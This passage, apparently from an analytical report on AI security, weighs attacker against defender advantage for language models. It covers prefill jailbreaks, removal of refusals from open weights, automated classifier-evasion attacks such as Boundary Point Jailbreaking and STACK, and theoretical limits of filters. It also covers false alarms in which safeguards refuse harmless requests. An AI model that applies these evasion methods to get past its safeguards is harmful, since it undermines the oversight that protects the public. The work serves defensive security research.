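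Long context therefore favours attackers on the whole, although a developer can cap the length of inputs or scan them. Some designs that reduce the computation needed for long inputs could also make separation harder. Linear attention, for example, doesn't compute an individual weight for each earlier token, so the gates in Heads of Security would have nothing to adjust.

### Images, audio and expert routing

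Images make white-box attacks easier to compute. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. In text, an attacker can only swap one token for another, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a swap. When Pandya and colleagues examined GCG's failure against SecAlign, they found that choosing swaps with gradients worked hardly better than choosing them without.

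Foerster and colleagues used this method on advertising banners, altering the pixels so that the model reading the screen reported plausible but false positions for the buttons it was looking for. An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the changes, and altered images often fail against a different model. Developers are therefore better protected if they keep the weights private and check one model's reading against another's, though Foerster and colleagues designed their attack to make the false reading look right to such a checker. Sound can also change in tiny steps, so audio attacks should be easy to compute too, but this is an inference from the form of the input, not a measurement.

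Whether expert routing favours attackers or defenders is less clear. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few sub-networks, called experts, to process each token, so the model can be large without using all its parameters every time. If refusals depended on a handful of experts, someone with the weights could find those experts and switch them off. A black-box attacker could only try to find wording that the router happened to send to other experts.

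The RL-Hammer results allow a rough comparison, because GPT-OSS-20B routes tokens among experts and Llama-3.3-70B does not. The attack succeeded almost every time against both undefended models, and more than 80 per cent of the time against both when SecAlign was applied. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of routing, but routing didn't protect GPT-OSS-20B from injections.

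### Refusals that are easy to bypass

Refusal training often affects mainly the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has begun to comply tends to continue, because its training contained few replies that changed course halfway. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies the prefill jailbreak, which exploits this tendency. The attacker must control how the reply begins. This is always possible with an open-weight model, but a commercial model is vulnerable only if the developer's interface allows it. Developers lose little by removing that feature.

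Training a model to stop a harmful reply at any point would protect open-weight models too. If the model had an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping at each sentence, it would stop within the first ten sentences 89 per cent of the time. The training might also make it abandon harmless replies more often.

Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in whatever order is easiest, rather than writing from left to right. Training that concentrates refusal in the opening words may therefore work badly if later text is already in place. Some of these models can also revise what they have written, which might let them remove a harmful reply before anyone reads it. Both effects are predictions based on the models' design, and results on small open models may not apply to larger ones.

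Refusal can also be concentrated inside the network. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in the open-weight models they studied depended on a single direction, a pattern in the models' internal values. Cancelling the pattern made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models Than a Single Direction* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal.

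Spreading refusal over many directions would give someone with the weights more to remove, but they could still remove refusals by fine-tuning. A concentrated refusal signal may even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company can read the signal with an activation probe, which takes little compute, while outsiders can't edit the network's activations to cancel it.

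## What the attacker can see and change

The second premise of the argument for attacker advantage is that attempts are cheap and attackers learn from each one. How far this holds depends on the attacker's access to the model. Someone who has downloaded a model can inspect every number it computed during a failed attempt, then try again for the price of the electricity. If a company keeps its weights private, attackers can't see those numbers, but they still learn something from every reply. On a well-guarded commercial service, they may learn only that the attempt failed.

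### Seven levels of access

The table lists seven kinds of access, starting with the most useful to an attacker.

| Access | What the attacker gains | Defences it makes useless |
|---|---|---|
| Editable weights | Full control of a private copy | Refusals, and every safeguard outside the network |
| Gradients | The direction in which to change a prompt | Refusals that hold only because trial and error rarely beats them |
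| Fine-tuning through an API | The power to retrain the model on chosen examples | Refusal training, but not filters on the finished model |
| Control over the start of the reply | A reply that has already begun to comply | Refusals that depend on the first few words |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to choosing other words | Refusals that would otherwise hide a near miss |
| Classifier scores | How close a prompt came to passing the filter | Filters that would otherwise hide a near miss |
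| Blocked or allowed | At most one bit per attempt | None by itself |

The order is only approximate. Gradients usually come with the weights, so someone attacking a closed model has to use gradients from a similar open one. They may get more from the closed model's fine-tuning service. FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro could all be fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

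Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, calculated what different kinds of feedback are worth. Suppose each response gives the attacker I bits of information about whether an attack will succeed, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. To cut the chance of failure to ε, the attacker needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε) ÷ I

queries. For a 1 per cent chance of failure, that is about 660 queries at 0.01 bits each, or 66 at 0.1 bits.

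Tests of the formula covered seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, and used jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack. Attackers who adapted to the responses needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answer, about 100 when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they could read the model's full reasoning. Attackers who only reworded the request needed far more, and extra feedback did not help them. A jailbreak counted as successful if a moderation tool flagged the reply as harmful. This is a lenient standard, so the differences between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

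A blocked-or-allowed signal carries a full bit of information only if both outcomes are equally likely. If one attempt in 10,000 gets through, the signal carries about 0.0015 bits on average, because the attacker could nearly always have guessed the result. This is why a strong filter that reveals nothing else seems hard to attack by trial and error.

### Open weights

Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes real progress in protecting closed models but much less in protecting models whose weights attackers can change. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute attacks models for many of the leading developers.

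Attackers often don't need to change the weights, because they can write the start of the model's reply themselves, which is called a prefill jailbreak. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each, on 50 open-weight models. It used 179 harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful only if one automated grader rated the answer as strong practical help and another judged it harmful.

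With all 23 kinds of opening available, the success rate was close to 100 per cent for nearly every model, and 75 per cent for Qwen3-Next Thinking, one of the most resistant. Without the openings, most of the models refused fairly well, though DeepSeek-R1 answered 83 per cent of requests at least once in 115 attempts. Larger models were generally no safer, and in one family they were easier to attack. Struppek and colleagues tentatively link this to the family's mixture-of-experts design, but one family isn't enough evidence to show whether routing was the cause.

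GPT-OSS-120B seemed much tougher when the attacker wrote the start of its reasoning, giving harmful answers to only 25 per cent of requests. When the attacker bypassed the reasoning and wrote the start of the final answer, the model gave harmful answers to at least 99 per cent. Bypassing the reasoning also lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 96.2 per cent by between 10 and 54 percentage points, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. But an opening written specially for this model worked on 92 per cent of requests and lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points.

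Struppek and colleagues also tested copies of three models whose weights other people had edited to remove refusals. These copies answered 78 to 98 per cent of the harmful requests, about the same share as the original models answered when the attacker could try every opening. For the two Qwen models, an AI judge usually preferred the edited copy's answers, but for GPT-OSS-120B it usually preferred the original's. Training an open model to resist prefilling would therefore give little protection by itself, since attackers could edit the weights instead. None of these tests checked whether the answers were factually correct.

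Poor refusal training can make even these techniques unnecessary. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, in *Security Stress Test*, attacked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's own API. The model refused every harmful request they put to it directly, but three attacks got past it almost every time:

| Attack | Access needed | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
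| Public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model | User prompt | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | User prompt and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled reply | Both prompts and the start of the reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attack that needed the least access was a jailbreak someone else had already written, so it also took the least time. DeepSeek can block it only on its own service.

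Open weights could also help people attack closed models, if a jailbreak developed with an open model's gradients transfers to a closed one. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that no such attack was known to have produced a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against Anthropic's classifiers or GPT-5's input classifier. The likely reason is that attackers have no close copy of these classifiers to develop attacks on.

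### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Attackers can remove refusals from an open model, so its developer's best remaining option is to limit the model's dangerous knowledge, for example by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text relevant to biological weapons and some without it.

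The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a long list of specialist vocabulary. This discarded 8 to 9 per cent of documents, many of them probably harmless. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. On one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they were not noticeably worse outside biology.

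Filtering also stood up well to fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards for open models had mostly failed within a few hundred steps of training on harmful material, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous subjects.

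However, a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passages could read them directly, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project where the hard part is understanding and combining many technical papers.

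Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose weights it published in early November 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws even though nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two stages of training, removed that material from both, and kept the general programming tasks.

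The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 per cent. The released version failed twice as often, but an attacker could make up much of the difference by trying again. If every task were equally hard, the released version would reach 90.5 per cent in four or five attempts instead of three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more.

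The cut was modest partly because the new model inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in its initial training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Another reason is that hacking is harder to separate from programming than virology is from the rest of science. The released model still did far better than Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. It did slightly worse than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which solved 85.7 per cent. An attacker who wanted those few extra points could use DeepSeek's model.

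Moonshot's stated aim for Kimi K3.1 Pro was to avoid extending what attackers could already do, rather than to make the model harmless. It argues that the model is still weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old code. But those closed models come with safeguards and account checks, so a slightly weaker open model may still be more useful to an attacker.

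### How cheaply the knowledge comes back

The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. That much computing was not enough to undo the filtering, but the experiment doesn't show how much would be.

Other experiments trained models until they recovered the missing knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 92 million tokens of the forbidden material to catch up with an unfiltered model. That was about seven times the 13 million needed by a model whose developers had tried to erase the knowledge after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical text and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Compared with erasure, recovery took 1.5 times as many training tokens when whole documents had been filtered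 out and 13 times as many when individual tokens had been removed.

These figures are less impressive when compared with the scale of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens in their attack, about 0.05 per cent of the text they had trained each model on. If recovery took ten times as many, that would still be only about half a per cent. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also found that recovery takes a smaller share of pretraining compute as models grow, so by that measure scale favours the attacker, even if the attack takes more compute in total.

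Attackers may find it harder to get suitable text than computing power. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text. Filtering out viral data lowered the correlation between a model's predictions and laboratory results for viral proteins by 0.116. Fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and other data roughly halved the gap, and training on the withheld data closed it. An attacker who can't get the withheld data may be left with a worse model.

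Filtering controls what a model has learned by the time it is released, but not how quickly it can learn more. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports an experiment that rescaled some of a model's weights without changing its outputs. After 293 steps of further training, the rescaled model reached 69.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. A developer who wants lasting protection therefore has to make the model slow to learn the dangerous subject.

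In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that pushed the model away from medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The trade-off with other knowledge improved as models grew, which is encouraging, but the models were small and medical papers are only a stand-in for dangerous material.

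Nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost to restore Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing skills. The model's size offers some protection, because the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. However, only one person has to pay for the restoration, because others can download the restored model if that person publishes it.

### One bit per query

Developers of closed models can keep attackers at the lowest level of access, where they learn only whether the system blocked them. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026, is the best test so far of how much this helps. The attack starts with easier versions of the problem and works towards the real one. It concentrates its queries on cases where the result is uncertain, so that each result gives the attacker more information.

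Davies and colleagues used it against the classifiers that screened biology requests to two commercial models in November 2025. The result in each case was a short string of odd-looking text that stopped the classifier from flagging the request that followed it:

| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with basic follow-up prompting |
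| OpenAI's input classifier, guarding GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% |

The scores measure how much specific technical detail the answers contained, excluding attempts that produced no answer. The questions had not been used to develop the attack, so the results show that the same string worked across the domain. Davies and colleagues believe this was the first fully automated attack to produce a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic knew of no earlier one.

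Hiding feedback forced the attacker to make far more queries than in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, although those had easier targets. But each query cost less than a tenth of a cent, so even 660,000 were affordable. Both halves of the premise therefore held here, because attempts were cheap and the attacker found a way to learn from almost no feedback.

The $330 excludes most of what the attack required, including the months its inventors spent developing it. But anyone who has the method can reuse it when a developer replaces a classifier. The inventors left important details out of their paper, watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the rest, and concluded that rebuilding it would still take substantial work.

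Davies and colleagues also got past the main model's refusals with a simple jailbreak that a person had found, so they needed the automated search only against the classifiers. A refusal then usually meant that the classifier had blocked the request. If the main model had been much harder to jailbreak, each refusal would have been more ambiguous.

Finally, they worked from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The companies would probably have closed an ordinary account with so many flagged requests long before the search finished.

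Zhu and colleagues tested whether evading a classifier more thoroughly makes the model's answers worse. Among 135 strings from a single run of the attack, those that fooled the classifier most completely did no more damage to the model's performance than the rest.

Developers could try to make the one remaining bit less reliable. Anthropic's early analysis suggests that choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each request may help, even if the attack can beat either of them alone. The two would disagree mostly about borderline cases, which are the ones the attacker learns from. An attacker could repeat each query to average out the randomness, but that would multiply the number of queries and flags. Honest users with borderline questions would also get inconsistent results, with the same request sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked.

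## Classifiers and monitors around the model

The third premise of the argument for attacker advantage is that an attacker needs only one success. When a system has several safeguards, the attacker needs a single prompt that beats all of them. That may be much harder than beating one safeguard or barely harder, depending on whether the safeguards fail on the same prompts and on what attackers learn from a blocked attempt.

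### When a second filter helps

Suppose a developer puts two filters around a model, and each lets through one harmful prompt in 1,000. If they fail independently, an attacker who learns only whether the whole system blocked an attempt will need about 1,000,000 attempts on average.

If the error message reveals which filter blocked the prompt, the attacker can get past the filters one at a time, in about 1,000 attempts each. That is about 2,000 attempts in total, so the second filter only doubles the attacker's work. This approach works only if the trick that gets past the first filter still works when the rest of the prompt changes.

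Shared weaknesses can do almost as much damage. If each filter passes a share p of harmful prompts, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two filters each miss an attack with probability p = 0.001 and their misses are uncorrelated, an attempt has a one in a million chance of passing both. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance rises to about one in 10,000, so the attacker needs about a hundredth as many attempts, even without knowing which filter blocked the failed ones.

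Some pairs of filters don't multiply the attacker's work. To save money, a developer may use a cheap filter to select prompts for an expensive one to check, and block a prompt only if both flag it. A harmful prompt then gets through if it gets past either filter. In the example, about one in 500 would get through, twice as many as with a single filter. The developer can compensate by making the cheap filter very sensitive, since its false alarms only trigger a second check.

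### Breaking the layers one at a time

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested the 2,000-attempt shortcut on a real system in *STACK*. They put an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. The best filter they found was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, prompted with a few worked examples. It outperformed several models that companies had released specifically as safety filters. An existing black-box attack, which rewords requests persuasively, got nothing past this filter in 40 attempts at each of a set of plainly harmful requests.

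STACK develops a separate trick for each component and combines them in one prompt. The attacker needs black-box access and has to know which component stopped each failed attempt. On the same requests, STACK succeeded 71 per cent of the time. The search took 507 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $1,500 at $3 an hour. The search for a trick against the input filter ran 20 times, for 1,024 rounds each, and tested candidates on 16 requests per round. Those runs required more than 300,000 checks, which would give a commercial developer plenty of chances to notice the attack.

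The layers still offered some protection because the tricks interfered with one another. The combined prompt sometimes distracted the model from the question, so STACK did worse than the simple rewording attack did on the unguarded model.

In a second version of the attack, the attacker didn't need to know which component had acted. McKenzie and colleagues developed the tricks on a stand-in system that they fully controlled, then used them on the target. The attack succeeded on 33 per cent of requests, with 15 processor-hours of preparation and up to 40 attempts per request. That figure may be slightly too high, because they chose their best tricks by testing them on the target's filters separately. But they argue that an attacker could choose tricks by testing complete prompts instead.

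The test favoured the defender in one respect, since the filters blocked 15 per cent of harmless requests, far more than most services could tolerate. But the filters were small open-weight models, probably much weaker than commercial classifiers, and they checked each reply only after the model had finished it. The transferred attack would have failed against an output filter that checks the reply as the model generates it. The test covered only English requests about weapons, as the team noted in an earlier summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025).

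The method carries over to commercial systems to some extent. McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time. Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a request, and attackers could infer this for GPT-5 by comparing successive requests.

The team recommends making all refusals look alike, whichever component is responsible. It also recommends running every stage even after an early one has flagged the prompt, so that a fast refusal doesn't reveal which stage flagged it. It advises developers to keep their filters, and closely related ones, out of open releases and public moderation services, where attackers could practise on them.

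Running every stage spends compute on answers that nobody will receive. Uniform refusals would also rule out notifying users when a classifier blocks a request, as Anthropic chose to do with Fable 5. Attackers can infer from that notice that they have got past the model's own refusals or never reached them.

### Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that inspired McKenzie and colleagues' test. Its "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes thousands of prompts and replies based on the rules. The developers then translate and reword them, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and train the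 classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can rewrite the rules and generate new data.

The system has two filters. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful. The input classifier blocks harmful prompts, including those meant to set up a code the output classifier couldn't read.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The defence also depends on the surrounding software stopping replies that the classifier flags. One person seemed to have succeeded, but only because a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

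The prototype that faced the 3,000 hours of attacks refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. This version raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

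### One classifier for the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced these two filters with an exchange classifier to stop the scattered requests and coded replies that got past them. The classifier checks the prompt first, then reads the reply in batches alongside the prompt.

They then reduced the computation the system needs in two steps. The table compares the four designs. A serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

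| Design | Serious flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

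The exchange classifier halved the rate of serious flaws but needed 50 per cent more compute. Four attacks on the separate filters answered all eight questions at the required level of detail, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did as well, and it took 100 hours to find.

These results are encouraging but rest on little data. If the first two designs had the same rate of flaws per attempt, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 flaws about a quarter of the time by chance. Those two designs also guarded different Claude models. The 100 hours come from a single attack.

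The two-stage cascade is the money-saving arrangement in which a prompt has to fool only one filter. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10 per cent to a second classifier about three times as large, which decides whether to block. If the second costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units

which is less than half the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. Newer classifier models and more efficient software helped bring the total saving to 5.4-fold. To limit the risk from a weak first stage, Anthropic made it sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of its recorded attacks.

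Paid testers found serious flaws in the cascade about as often as in the exchange classifier. None found a way to get answers to all eight questions at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the bounty results had overstated how hard the cascade was to break. Manual tests will probably continue to overstate this, because automated searches such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking can try far more prompts than a person can.

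In the final design, an activation probe on the protected model replaces the small first classifier. The probe escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic to an external classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system. They found one serious flaw, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a steady rate, the result gives 95 per cent confidence that testers like these would need at least 580 hours on average to find one. The experts who broke the cascade might need much less time.

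The final design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and a twenty-ninth as much as the separate filters. If the separate filters still added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run a model, the final design would add less than 1 per cent.

Much of the fall in refusals came from something other than the new designs. The refusal rate was 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper and 0.05 per cent for the final design, but it was only 0.073 per cent for Anthropic's rebuilt version of the separate filters.

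Even so, this is unusually good evidence of a change that favours defenders. Running costs fell 29-fold, while attacks became no easier to find and probably harder. The comparison leaves out staff costs, which may be considerable. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

### Why a probe makes different mistakes

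A linear probe multiplies each of the model's internal values by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a is the list of internal values, w the list of weights and b a constant, the estimated probability of harm is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

Cunningham and colleagues used values from every layer of the network, which worked better than using only some layers. They smoothed the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger a block.

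Training such a probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must judge unfinished replies. A harmful reply may open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. Anthropic's training method gives the most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe can learn to flag a reply only when the harmful part appears.

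The calculation takes very little compute. On Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers, the probe did almost as well as an external classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two did substantially better than either alone. Combining two external classifiers helped only modestly, because their scores were more closely correlated with each other than with the probe's.

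A plausible explanation is that external classifiers have to infer a request's meaning from the text alone, so wording that confuses one tends to confuse the other. The probe uses the internal values of the answering model, which has to decode a disguised request before it can help. Those values may reflect the decoded meaning even if a smaller model couldn't decode the text.

However, the recorded attacks were not designed to beat the probe and the classifier together. An adaptive attacker would look for prompts that both miss, so their errors may overlap more in a real attack. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

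Attackers with enough access to a model can fool its probes. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which white-box attacks reliably hid harmful content from probes, and other work in which fine-tuning taught models to evade certain monitors of their activations. A company can prevent the white-box attacks by keeping its weights private, and the fine-tuning attacks by not letting customers fine-tune the model in that way.

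The same paper tests a black-box attack in which an ordinary language model writes candidate prompts and improves them over several rounds. The attack needs no gradients or training, but it needs feedback on the probe's response. In a commercial system, the attacker may see only the combined result of the probe, the classifier and the model.

Probes can also fail without such careful attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports failures on long inputs, which an attacker could produce by adding text. Google DeepMind also had success pairing probes with language models prompted as classifiers, a combination similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic has since built a probe into another model, Claude Opus 5, where it checks every request and escalates anything suspicious, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

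### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter has to use less computation than the model it guards, or the developer could use the filter as the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap can let attackers get past the filter. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that take a set amount of computation to open. In the best-known design, opening the puzzle means squaring a number repeatedly. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more processors doesn't help. The sender can create the puzzle quickly by using secret information.

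Suppose a harmful request is inside a puzzle that takes a million steps to open. A model that can perform a million steps can read the request, but a filter limited to 10,000 can't. The filter might block anything that looks like a puzzle, so in the proof the attacker hides the puzzle in the random variation in wording that ordinary prompts contain.

According to the main theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful outputs. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem depends on the existence of secure time-lock puzzles, a standard assumption in cryptography.

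Ball and colleagues prove a related result for output filters. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it applies when the harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A recipe for a known poison is much easier to judge, so the result matters less for filters in such narrow domains.

None of this proves that every real model has an affordable jailbreak. The main theorem shows that an unprotectable model exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct, which has a built-in ability to extract and solve the puzzles, may behave in contrived ways. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result. The theorem also does not estimate what an attack on a particular commercial model would cost,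 or establish whether the answers would be useful.

The underlying gap is real, though, and Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) exploited it in four commercial chat services with only black-box access (*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*). They found that reliable detection would take 3 to 70 times as long as ordinary filtering.

The problem is worst for a text filter that uses little compute at the front of a cascade, because a prompt it fails to flag never reaches the stronger classifier. Giving that filter as much compute as the model would solve this, but might double the cost of serving every user. A probe is a better solution because it uses computation the model has already done, and the theorem concerns filters outside the model. However, a probe is not guaranteed to recognise a hidden request.

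The model can also monitor its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that follows each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. The check takes little extra compute because the model's processing of the conversation is still in memory.

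Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94 per cent of those labelled high priority, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. Anthropic reports that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

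A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final classifier system. That would be too high for automatic blocking but may be acceptable for choosing conversations to review. Self-assessment also comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer. A prompt that gets a model to produce a harmful answer may also cause it to classify that answer as harmless, so self-assessment could fail on the same prompts as refusal training.

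### What false alarms cost

Because serious misuse is rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are serious attempts at misuse. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of the rest will block 990 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38 per cent, it would block about 380,000 harmless requests.

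Some defences look effective only if one ignores the safe requests they wrongly refuse. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences on six small open-weight models. One defence, Self-Defend, makes the model examine a request before answering. It cut the share of unsafe requests that Gemma 2 answered from 11 per cent to zero, but the model then refused more than half of a set of safe prompts that contained alarming words. LlamaGuard, a separate classifier that checks the output, made little difference to safety on most of the models. The study tested plain unsafe requests rather than jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about how well the defences resist them.

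Anthropic accepted an unusual number of false alarms when it launched Fable 5. Its cybersecurity classifiers block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that margin was much wider than at any previous launch. Fable 5 also initially blocked almost all biology requests.

False alarms do less harm if flagged requests fall back to a weaker model instead of being refused. If the weaker model's answer is 80 per cent as useful to the user, a false alarm does a fifth of the harm a refusal would. The developer could then accept five times as many false alarms for the same total harm to honest users.

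The loss can still be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which safeguards cut Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. The test probably marked blocked questions as wrong instead of sending them to a fallback model, since an older Opus model can answer most such questions correctly. On a set of agent tasks where the fallback did operate, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6 per cent for those diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty.

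Safeguards also interrupt work unrelated to the danger. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out this gap in Anthropic's own results in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Anthropic warns customers to expect frequent fallbacks even in routine security work.

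A better classifier can flag fewer harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote its rules to permit more harmless questions, generated new training data and retrained the biology classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally blocked dangerous requests but gave no figures for how well it resisted jailbreaks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, so the model remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

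Fixing a jailbreak can raise the false-alarm rate. After the Amazon report that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Even a minor jailbreak can therefore cause lasting inconvenience for honest users.

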